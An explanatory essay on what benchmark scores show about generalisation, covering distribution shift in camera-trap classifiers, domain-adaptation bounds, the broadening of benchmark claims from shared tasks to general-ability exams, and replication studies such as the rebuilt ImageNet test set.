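# Transfer and robustness in AI benchmarks, and the evidence for claims that models generalise

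## What do transfer, robustness and generalisation mean in a benchmark result?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which AI researchers use to compare models. The items may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or faulty programs to repair, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. On its own, a score describes only how the model did on those items, but most readers want to know how it would do on similar items outside the set.

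*Generalisation* is good performance on data the model did not see in training, whether or not those data resemble the training data. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when the inputs or conditions change. *Transfer* means that a score, an improvement or a ranking on one dataset, task or domain carries over to another. Authors use all three terms loosely, so "the model generalises well" can be a modest claim or a very strong one.

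Ecologists who photograph wildlife with motion-triggered cameras, known as camera traps, collect far more pictures than they can look through, so they train models to identify the species. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) notes that these pictures are now a standard example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on.

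### What a held-out test measures

To build the classifier, a team gathers and labels photographs, then splits them at random. The model learns from the larger part, the training set. The team keeps back the rest as the held-out test set, because a model can do well on its training photographs by memorising them.

Write P for the source of the photographs: these cameras, in these places and seasons, with these people doing the labelling. Write f for the model, x for a photograph and y for its correct label. The scoring rule ℓ gives 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one. The error on source P is then the average over everything that P could produce:

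R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Nobody can compute R_P(f) exactly without all the photographs, but the team can compute the average of ℓ over its held-out photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together make this average a sound estimate of R_P(f): the test photographs must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from P, and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers implies that the average is likely to be close to R_P(f).

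All of this concerns P. Let Q be a different source, say cameras in another park, with error R_Q(f). The gap between the two is

R_Q(f) − R_P(f)

and a held-out test on P leaves it unknown. A thousand more test photographs from P would sharpen the estimate of R_P(f) and add nothing about Q.

The gap can be large. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) used 47,279 pictures from 36 Canadian locations. Their best network design classified 95.6% of pictures correctly at locations it had seen in training and 68.7% at new locations, a gap of 26.9 percentage points. The networks were older and the dataset was modest, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models, but its cause is more general. As Fergus (2026) explains in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, a fixed camera photographs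 the same background repeatedly, and a model can learn the background along with the animal. A random split puts pictures with the same background in both the training set and the test set.

Some datasets let researchers measure both errors. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) uses a version of iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset, with 129,809 training images from 243 cameras, 8,154 test images from the same cameras, and another 42,791 from 48 different cameras.

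### Three ways for sources to differ

The inputs can change while the correct label for any given input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a classifier trained on daylight pictures might be tested on infrared pictures taken at night, where the correct label for a fox is still "fox". *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the starker example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons.

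Label frequencies can change while each kind of animal looks the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a medical example. Because diseases cause symptoms, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. This kind of shift alone can change the animal classifier's score. Schneider and colleagues found that, at familiar locations, their models recognised on average 97.1% of the pictures of species with over 1,000 images and 75.0% for species with fewer than 500. If nine in ten pictures show species from the first group and the rest show species from the second, accuracy is about 95%. In a park where the split is half and half, the same model would score about 86%, even though it recognises each species as well as before.

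Finally, the relation between inputs and labels can change, which textbooks call concept shift. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) gives a Colombian example. In 2025 taxonomists revised the species complex around the porcupine *Coendou quichua* and described a new species, *Coendou vossi*. The same photograph of one of these animals now has a different correct label.

Lipton and colleagues use "label shift" to mean a change in how often each label occurs. Others use it to mean a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so it is safer to describe the change than to rely on the term.

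Real data sources rarely differ in only one way. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, lists lighting, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of animals among the things that vary from one camera trap to the next. A measured gap in performance combines the effects of all these differences, which need different remedies. If only the label frequencies have changed, a method from Lipton and colleagues can estimate the new frequencies from the model's predictions on unlabelled pictures and correct for them, whereas if a species has a new name, somebody has to supply new labels.

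### Six claims, from narrow to broad

Claims about a benchmark result form a rough ladder.

| Claim | For the animal-photo classifier | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. These test items | It named 95% of these test photographs correctly | Nothing |
| 2. New items from the same source | It would name about 95% of other photographs from the same cameras and seasons | The items |
| 3. The same task from another source | It names the same species well at cameras in another park | The place, equipment and mix of animals |
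| 4. Another task in the domain | It, or a model built on it, also counts animals or tells feeding from resting | The question about the picture |
| 5. Another domain | It also helps to read chest X-rays | The subject matter |
| 6. Use outside any test | Rangers who rely on it make better decisions | The people, the costs of error and everything the test left out |

Even generalising from a benchmark's questions to similar ones takes some care. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they have to account for chance in which questions were included. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized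 accuracy.

The next step depends on what counts as the same task. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, distinguish a *learning problem*, one dataset plus one metric, from a *task*, an abstract description such as "animal classification". Many learning problems can fit the same task description and still differ in ways it leaves out. For example, DeepFaune, an open French classifier that Fergus tested on British pictures, uses one label, "squirrel", for all squirrel species. In Britain the law protects the red squirrel and lists the grey as invasive, so a British warden needs a classifier that tells the two apart.

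Anyone making a claim about other tasks or domains also has to state what carries over. A species classifier has no output for "feeding", but its builders can reuse the trained network as the starting point for more training. Fergus did this with DeepFaune, and training on about 4,270 cropped images, 10% of those available, gave similar accuracy on the British test pictures to training on all of them. A general-purpose model can instead attempt the new task *zero-shot*, without any training examples for it. Both count as transfer, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

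The top claim on the ladder, that the labels are useful, does not always require every claim below it. A reserve whose cameras never move needs only the same-source claim and evidence that the labels are useful. For a feeder that must open for grey squirrels and stay shut to reds, one particular error must be rare, and high average accuracy would not show that it is.

### Scores, gains and rankings

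At each step, three things may carry over: a score (the model is 90% accurate), a gain (the new model beats the old one by five points) and a ranking (the new model is better). Suppose two models score 90% and 85% on one source. If they score 70% and 65% on another, the gain has carried over but the scores have not. If they score 70% and 69%, only the ranking has carried over. If every score carries over exactly, the gains and rankings must too.

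Fergus's comparison has an example of a steady score with an unstable ranking. On 20,212 British pictures, a version of DeepFaune retrained for British species got 88.8% right under strict species labels, against 56.5% for the latest original DeepFaune. Under the original's coarser labels the retrained model again got 88.8%, but the original got 91.4%. The pictures and the models were the same, and the order reversed. (The second difference was not statistically significant once Fergus allowed for the fact that pictures from the same contributor resemble each other.)

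In image classification, model rankings usually replicate across datasets to a surprising degree, but accuracy figures do not, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that, across many models, accuracy on shifted data tends to rise predictably with accuracy on ordinary test data. These findings are about particular models and datasets, and do not follow from the definitions of transfer, robustness and generalisation.

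### What theory can promise about a new source

If Q can differ from P in any way, a test on P guarantees nothing about performance on Q. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but their labels are swapped. A classifier that was perfect on P would get every label wrong on Q, and inspecting the photographs would not reveal the change.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can still guarantee for problems with two labels, such as "deer" and "not deer". They call P the source and Q the target. Leaving out a term for the finite size of the samples, their bound is

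R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The target error is at most the source error, plus a measure of the distance between the source and target distributions, plus the combined error of the best single model for both. Two models of the kind under study may disagree with each other at different rates on inputs from P and inputs from Q. The distance d is twice the largest difference between those rates across all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(g) + R_Q(g) that any single model g can reach.

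The proof takes three steps. Let g be that best joint model.

1. The error of f on Q is at most the error of g on Q plus the rate at which f and g disagree there.
2. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on Q exceeds their rate on P by at most ½ d(P, Q).
3. On P the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most R_P(f) + R_P(g) of the time.

Adding these up gives the bound.

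An ordinary held-out test gives the source error. The distance needs no labels from Q, and Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell P's inputs from Q's. The less accurate this classifier is, the closer P and Q are. But λ contains R_Q(g), an error on the target, which cannot be measured without labels from Q. In the swapped-labels case, the perfect classifier's source error is 0, and the distance is also 0 because the photographs are identical. Any answer that is right on P is wrong on Q, so every model's two errors add up to 1. λ is therefore 1 and accounts for the whole failure.

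Ben-David and colleagues point out that with enough labelled target data to estimate λ, there would be no need to adapt a model from another source. In their experiments, which applied models trained to judge one kind of Amazon product review to another kind, they assumed λ was negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for clothes. That assumption is sensible for this task, but they did not measure λ. The rest of the bound did not give usable numbers either. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. More distant sources did lead to higher error, as the bound suggests. Because the bound is only an upper limit on error, a large value does not show that a model will fail.

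A richer family of models does not solve the problem. It lowers λ or leaves it unchanged, because there are more candidates for the best joint model, but it also raises the distance or leaves it unchanged, because there are more pairs of models that might disagree.

So a broad claim needs a direct test, which means collecting data from Q, labelling some of it and counting the errors. About 400 independently drawn photographs are enough to estimate accuracy to within roughly five percentage points either way, but the result applies only to Q. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* reports that a classifier trained on 3 million American camera-trap pictures had 96.8% accuracy in its ordinary test, but between 36% and 91% on datasets from elsewhere.

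### Two kinds of validity, and a way to sort the tests

A result has *external validity* if it holds outside the test that produced it. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its users say it measures. Validity theory, which comes from psychological testing, sets out what each kind of claim requires, and Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to benchmarks.

A benchmark that fails to measure the intended ability often also fails to predict performance on new data. A classifier that relies on backgrounds scores well for something other than recognising animals, and then does badly on pictures from a new camera. A benchmark can also have only one of these problems. A test made of sharp daytime portraits may measure species recognition well but predict little about performance on blurred night pictures. Conversely, a score may carry over to new data but measure the ability poorly.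 ImageNet, a well-known photo-labelling benchmark, long counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model would earn full marks for labelling a picture of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". Such a model might do as well on every new set of dog pictures, but the rule would still be a poor measure of whether the model knows what is in a photograph.

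Since "generalisation" covers so many different tests, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, built a taxonomy for sorting them, based on 619 experiments in 449 papers on language processing. It has five axes:

- the motive for the test, which may be practical use, comparison with human learning, whether the model has learned the intended task, or fairness;
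- the type of generalisation: recombining known parts, handling new grammatical structures, robustness to misleading patterns in the training data, or moving across tasks, languages or domains;
- the kind of shift, where their "label shift" is the change in the relation between inputs and labels;
- the origin of the shift, from naturally different collections to wholly artificial data;
- the stage at which the shift occurs, for instance between general pretraining and later training, or between training and test.

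The scheme was designed for text, but it fits the Canadian camera-trap experiment well enough. The experiment had a practical motive and tested generalisation across domains. The shift was mainly in the inputs, arose from splitting a natural collection by location, and occurred between the last stage of training and the test.

One category in the taxonomy, "assumed shift", covers studies that assume the test data differ from the training data without checking. Sometimes the researchers could not have checked because the model's developer has not released the training data, which is usually the case with commercial models. When Paez Salamanca asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to name the animals in 10,000 photographs of species found in Colombia, there was no way to tell which of the photographs, or how many similar ones, were in the model's training data. The study instead used the number of verified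 public photographs of each species on the website iNaturalist as a proxy. For species at the 10th percentile of that count, the predicted accuracy was 41% for mammals and between 6% and 12% for most other groups.

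## How did claims about AI models grow from one dataset to general ability?

Early benchmark results supported narrow claims, such as that one speech recogniser made fewer errors than another on the same recordings. Forty years later, companies present models' exam scores as evidence of general reasoning. The claims broadened in stages, and the people who built the benchmarks made some of the broader claims themselves.

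### From shared tasks to general-purpose tests

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces modern benchmarks to the *common task method*. Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted this method from the mid-1980s. Competitors each used a public set of labelled training data to build a rule for predicting the labels, and a referee scored the rules. The method spread through speech recognition and machine translation, where researchers who had updated their results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

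The tasks were practical and tightly defined. If an agency wanted Russian documents in English, a translation score measured roughly what it needed to know. The method also made it possible to compare systems. Before the US government launched its FERET face-recognition programme in 1993, only a few algorithms had results on a common set of photographs, so nobody could make an informed choice between algorithms.

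In image recognition, the typical claim was a record on a single dataset. CIFAR-10, which dates from 2009, is a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck". A record error rate on it was a claim about pictures of that size in those ten classes. ImageNet appeared in the same year and was meant to cover much more. Its creators wrote that it offered "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and one of them, Fei-Fei Li, later called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects". It had 20 times as many categories as the most popular earlier datasets and 100 times as many images, but a record on it was still a record on one dataset.

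Researchers next combined several datasets into single benchmarks. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), launched in 2018, and its harder successor SuperGLUE each gave a model one overall score across a handful of English-language tasks. The SuperGLUE paper says the benchmark was designed "to provide a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding". The reasoning was that a person who knows a language can use that knowledge in any task that involves it, so a model that understands language should do well on many tasks. In 2019, Google researchers built a similar suite for images, the 19-task VTAB (Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark), whichrated a network's image representations by how well they adapted to varied new tasks with few examples.

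Companies then made even broader claims. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE consists of eight tasks: four on question answering, two on whether one statement follows from another, one on the meanings of words and one on which words refer to the same thing.

Researchers who used these suites usually gave a model extra training on each task before testing it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on the large language model GPT-3, dropped that step. It claimed that GPT-3 could attempt a task from an instruction alone (zero-shot) or from a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot). A year later, OpenAI made a similar zero-shot claim for images with its CLIP model. These claims were of a new kind because they concerned tasks for which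 nobody had specifically prepared the model. They are also harder to check, since training data drawn from much of the web may include the task, or even the test questions.

Broad exams followed, including MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2020. Its creators wrote that it "measures how well text models can learn and apply knowledge encountered during pretraining". *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) compares this description with that of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test from 2025. Its creators called it "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind with broad subject coverage", and had first planned to name it "Humanity's Last Stand". They also cautioned that a good score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence (AGI),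 roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do.

All of these are famous benchmarks, and fame may favour bold descriptions. Ordinary papers could have changed less, or more.

### What counts of values and words can tell

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in total, and noted every quality that a sentence treated as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers and generalisation in 89%. Robustness, which they recorded separately, was not among the six most common values. The sixth, novelty, appeared in 77%.

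The 89% includes claims much narrower than general ability. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis that reports an earlier round of the same project, explains that the papers used "generalisation" in a narrow technical sense, such as avoiding a gap between training and test results. That is a claim about new items from the same source, near the bottom of the ladder. Some sentences counted towards the total without claiming even that much. In one example from an appendix to *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, the writers state that they do not cover generalisation to test data. Many of the robustness examples concern resistance to adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to fool a model, rather than performance on data from a new place.

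The labelling also took judgement. Pairs of readers who labelled the same paper agreed only moderately about its values once the team allowed for chance, and generalisation was at 79% in the earlier round. More tellingly, researchers who tested on several datasets rarely justified their choice or gave reasons to expect the same results beyond those datasets.

None of this shows whether appeals to generalisation became more common, because Birhane and colleagues pooled the four years and left comparisons between them to future work. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise language about performance and ran it on NeurIPS papers going back to 1987. Such language seemed to become gradually more common, though they advise caution about this result. Their classifiers for most other values were too inaccurate to be of much use.

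Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, covered far more papers in much less depth. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, including generalisability, built classifiers from lists of words and phrases, and ran them on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Seven of the ten values became more common in robotics, computer vision, language processing and machine learning. The paper does not name the seven or give figures for them, so generalisability may not be among them. It does list generalisability as a value that AI abstracts emphasise, often through phrases such as "works in a variety of tasks" or "adapts to unseen tasks".

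*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that promotional language in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 words per 100 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. Words about novelty reached about 2.2 times their 2015 rate, and words about scale about three times. The rise in words about scale is weak evidence that claims became broader, because these words can just as easily describe the size of a dataset or model, and both grew enormously in those years.

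AI writing tools make any word count that runs past 2022 harder to interpret, and "robust" is one of the words associated with these tools. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. The share of abstracts containing "robust" rose from 1.7% in 2021 to 5.1% in 2025, and the share of full texts rose from 16.7% to 41.8%. The share of abstracts was still 1.7% in 2022 and rose only after ChatGPT was released at the end of that year.

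The articles come from every field of science, and Thelwall and Kousha acknowledge that new topics and new authors can change vocabulary too. Still, a count of "robust" in recent AI papers would partly measure how often writing assistants use the word. Jiang and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their abstracts stop in 2022. It does affect Rangarajan and Krishnan's results, since the difference they found between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022, which they suspect is due to writing assistants.

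None of these studies counts the papers that claim a model works across domains. The evidence that such claims have grown comes from the wording of prominent papers and some indirect signs in the vocabulary of abstracts.

### What developers highlighted in 2025

Many claims that reach the public now appear in company announcements instead of papers. Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark in the main announcements of 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Developers highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of the releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total.

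Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. The most common, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. The 63.2% and 38.5% figures count each benchmark once, so a specialised test that one company used once counts as much as AIME. A reader of announcements would therefore see familiar tests more often than the 63.2% suggests, but would still struggle to compare many models on the same set of tests. Developers had also helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

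AI developers have presented the same test as evidence of different abilities. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and its creators describe it as a benchmark for "evaluating code capabilities", but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. Alibaba variously listed it under instructions, "post-training" and "text", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Programming takes reasoning, but the claim that a model reasons well also covers fields such as law and medicine, and a coding score supports that claim only if the ability carries over to those fields.

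The broadest claims are based on tests that cover many subjects. Nearly three-quarters of the announcements (74.5%) featured at least one of the five leading tests in the category Baack and colleagues call "general knowledge application".

| Test | What its creators wanted | Subject mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard questions for research on how people can supervise AI whose answers they cannot easily check | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
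| MMMU | College-level tasks that combine text and images | Engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17%, business 14%, art and design 11%, humanities and social science 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | A version of MMLU with more reasoning | Maths 11%, physics 11%, chemistry 9%, law 9%, engineering 8%, economics, health, psychology and business 7% each, biology 6%, philosophy 4%, computer science 3%, history 3%, other 8% |
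| MMLU | A measure of knowledge across many subjects | Science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) 33%, humanities 23%, social sciences 21%, other 23% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Closed-ended questions at the edge of scientific knowledge | Maths 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, other 9% |

Baack and colleagues conclude that all five benchmarks focus heavily on STEM subjects. This is clearly true of GPQA Diamond, which contains only STEM questions, and of Humanity's Last Exam, which is about 82% STEM if medicine counts. STEM makes up about half of MMLU-Pro and MMMU. For MMLU, where the share is a third, the description is exaggerated. Still, none of the five covers its subjects evenly, and none derives its mix of subjects from a definition of general knowledge.

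The benchmarks' stated aims differ as much as their subjects. MMMU and MMLU-Pro are meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a system that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. GPQA had the more specific aim of providing questions that experts can answer but other people cannot, even by searching the web, so that researchers could study how people might check an AI system that knows more than they do. Companies now quote GPQA scores as a headline measure of the model itself.

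Four of the five teams (all but MMLU's) also stress reasoning over knowledge, without defining the boundary between them. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam required questions that a web search would not answer. Baack and colleagues point out that this conflates scarce information with difficult inference. Contamination makes reasoning and knowledge even harder to tell apart, because a model can recall the answer to a question in its training data instead of working it out.

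Developers also kept citing a test after errors in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of the test in the announcements came after that report.

The survey leaves out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so it is evidence of how companies advertise their models but poor evidence of the full range of tests they run.

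### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues take their title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover, a puppet monster, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The rooms follow no system, with one for carrots and another for things that can tickle you. The last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

They make the same complaint about general benchmarks. A dataset is limited by who assembles it, where and when they do so, and what material they can get. General ability has no such limits, so success on the dataset cannot establish it, and expanding the dataset would not help.

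Raji and colleagues' two main cases are GLUE and ImageNet. GLUE's creators began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then removed those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve. They did not base the choice on a theory of language understanding. Raji and colleagues accept that a high GLUE score shows a model can handle all the included tasks, but they deny that this amounts to understanding language in general. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, an English lexical database that linguists had built for other purposes. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China.

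A finite test can support claims about the source it was drawn from, as an ordinary held-out test does, but GLUE had no known source. Nobody has listed the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody could draw a fair sample of them, and a GLUE ten times larger would have the same defect. On this reading, the objection is strong against claims of "general language understanding" and much weaker against a bounded claim, such as one about the letters that a particular tax office receives. Raji and colleagues would probably agree, since they recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions about a model, they suggest other methods, such as audits and error analysis.

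A defender of general benchmarks can reply that they need only rank models well, just as a badly calibrated thermometer still shows which of two rooms is warmer. Rankings of image classifiers usually carry over to other datasets, and a researcher choosing between two network designs may need only a ranking. This explains how ImageNet could be useful without mapping the entire world of objects.

The reply does not support claims about how good a model is, because a ranking cannot establish a level of ability. Microsoft's "milestone toward general AI" was a claim about level. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, illustrated the problem with two classic datasets. An accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist who wants to sort irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom may need 99% or more, and the better of two mushroom classifiers may still fall short of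 that.

Rankings can also depend on the mix of subjects that a test's creators choose. Suppose one model answers 90% of STEM questions correctly and 60% of all others, while a second answers 80% of both correctly. The first model would score about 85% on a test with the same share of STEM questions as Humanity's Last Exam, ahead of the second model's 80%. With MMLU's share, it would score about 70% and fall behind. Neither mix is the correct one for "general knowledge", so the reply needs evidence that real models keep their order when the mix changes.

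A useful ranking also needs scores for several models on the same test, preferably from someone with no stake in the result. For 146 of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues recorded, any comparison with rival models in the announcements came from a single developer promoting one of the models.

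## Does progress on one dataset hold on a newly collected one?

Researchers can check whether a model recognises cars in general by training it on one image dataset and testing it on photographs of cars from another. In 2011, Torralba and Efros noted in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that almost no papers ran this kind of test, so they ran it themselves.

Torralba and Efros began with a game called Name That Dataset, in which the player sees a picture and guesses which of 12 datasets it came from. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 pictures from each dataset got 39% of new pictures right, against 8% for guessing, even though most of the datasets aimed for a varied sample of the visual world and should have been very hard to tell apart. When they cropped the pictures to show only cars, from five datasets, it got 61%, against 20% for guessing. The cars themselves differed between datasets.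 Caltech-101 favoured side views, for instance, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

They then trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each one on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a car above those without one. The mean score was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different datasets. For Caltech-101, the score fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while for PASCAL VOC, a more varied dataset, it fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

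These averages mix up how well a classifier transfers with how hard each test set is. A classifier for people, trained on PASCAL, did better on the other datasets than on PASCAL itself, largely because two of them were easy. Holding the test set fixed gives a fairer comparison. On PASCAL's car pictures, the classifier trained on Caltech-101 reached 19.5%, the one trained on PASCAL 35.2% and the one trained on ImageNet 36.0%. Classifiers usually did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on, but a varied training set could prevent this.

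Datasets have since become far larger, and telling which dataset a picture came from has become easier. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million pictures from each of three web datasets. It named the right dataset for 84.7% of new pictures, where guessing would get 33.3%. They tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from six, and accuracy was below 80% in only four. All four included both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same archive of web pages.

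Some of the clues are unrelated to what the pictures show. Collections store pictures at different sizes, and shrinking them to a standard size leaves faint traces. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted real pictures into groups by content, without using the dataset names, and the groups matched the datasets 47% of the time. They call this near chance, but chance is 33%, and this kind of sorting can miss real but secondary differences. The collections probably do differ in content, but by less than the 84.7% suggests.

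A high score in the game shows only that two datasets differ. Finding out whether the difference affects a model's accuracy requires a separate test.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set as close as possible to the original. Researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade, and many had adjusted their models to do better on them. The high scores might therefore not have carried over to new pictures.

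The team repeated the original procedure:

1. They collected candidate pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, ImageNet's own source, and kept to a similar period of upload dates.
2. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 pictures and select those that showed a given class, such as a breed of dog. At least ten workers saw each grid.
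3. They hid some of the original test pictures in every grid. This told them what share of workers would select a typical original picture, a number they called the selection frequency.
4. For each of the 1,000 classes they drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, and removed any wrong labels by hand.

Accuracy on the 10,000 new pictures was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old test. The best model's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the score of AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed. The model that had been first came third, the one that had been fourth came first, and AlexNet stayed 64th. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and again found lower scores in nearly the same order.

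To look for the cause, they split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set, drawn from source P, and S′ the new one, drawn from source Q. Write R_S(f) for the share of S that model f gets wrong. Then

R_S′(f) − R_S(f) = [R_P(f) − R_S(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)] + [R_S′(f) − R_Q(f)]

A difference in accuracy between the old and new test sets can come from overfitting to the old pictures, a real difference between the sources of the two sets, or luck in drawing the new pictures. With 10,000 new pictures, luck accounts for about one point either way, so the other two causes must explain the rest.

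Recent models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than older ones did. Each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If overfitting were the main cause of the losses, recent models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning on the same pictures. This is strong evidence against overfitting that builds up over time but, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out a fixed amount that affects every model equally.

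For the other explanation, that the new pictures were slightly harder, they drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected pictures in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

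All three sets had correct labels, and the choice among them moved average accuracy by 14 points. That makes harder pictures a plausible cause. But the original pictures had an average frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the matched set should have been no harder. It may still have been harder because about ten workers per picture give only a rough estimate of the frequency. Some confusing pictures will get a high frequency by luck, and a search through a large pool will select them.

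Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, give separate evidence that how people choose pictures matters. They recreated ImageNet from web pictures chosen by caption alone, and ImageNet models did much worse on the new version. Shirali and Hardt explain the drop by suggesting that people who look at pictures when choosing them favour stereotypical examples of each class.

Harder pictures are therefore the better explanation, though Recht and colleagues could not say what made them hard. They seem to be hard mainly for models, since people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones in a small check on CIFAR-10.

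Model rankings are less reliable near the top. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) rescored models against corrected ImageNet labels. The original scores predicted the corrected scores well among the weaker half of the models, but less well among the strongest.

### Training the same designs on other data

Recht and colleagues tested models that were already trained, but a researcher who invents a new network design wants to know whether it will still beat older designs when other people train it on their own data.

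Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 network designs on 12 other image datasets, including food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. They used each design in three ways and measured the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

- When they kept the ImageNet-trained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the correlation was 0.99.
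- When they continued to train the whole network on the new data (fine-tuning), it was 0.96.
- When they trained the design from scratch on the new data alone, it was 0.55. On the five larger datasets it was 0.86, and on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training pictures it was 0.29.

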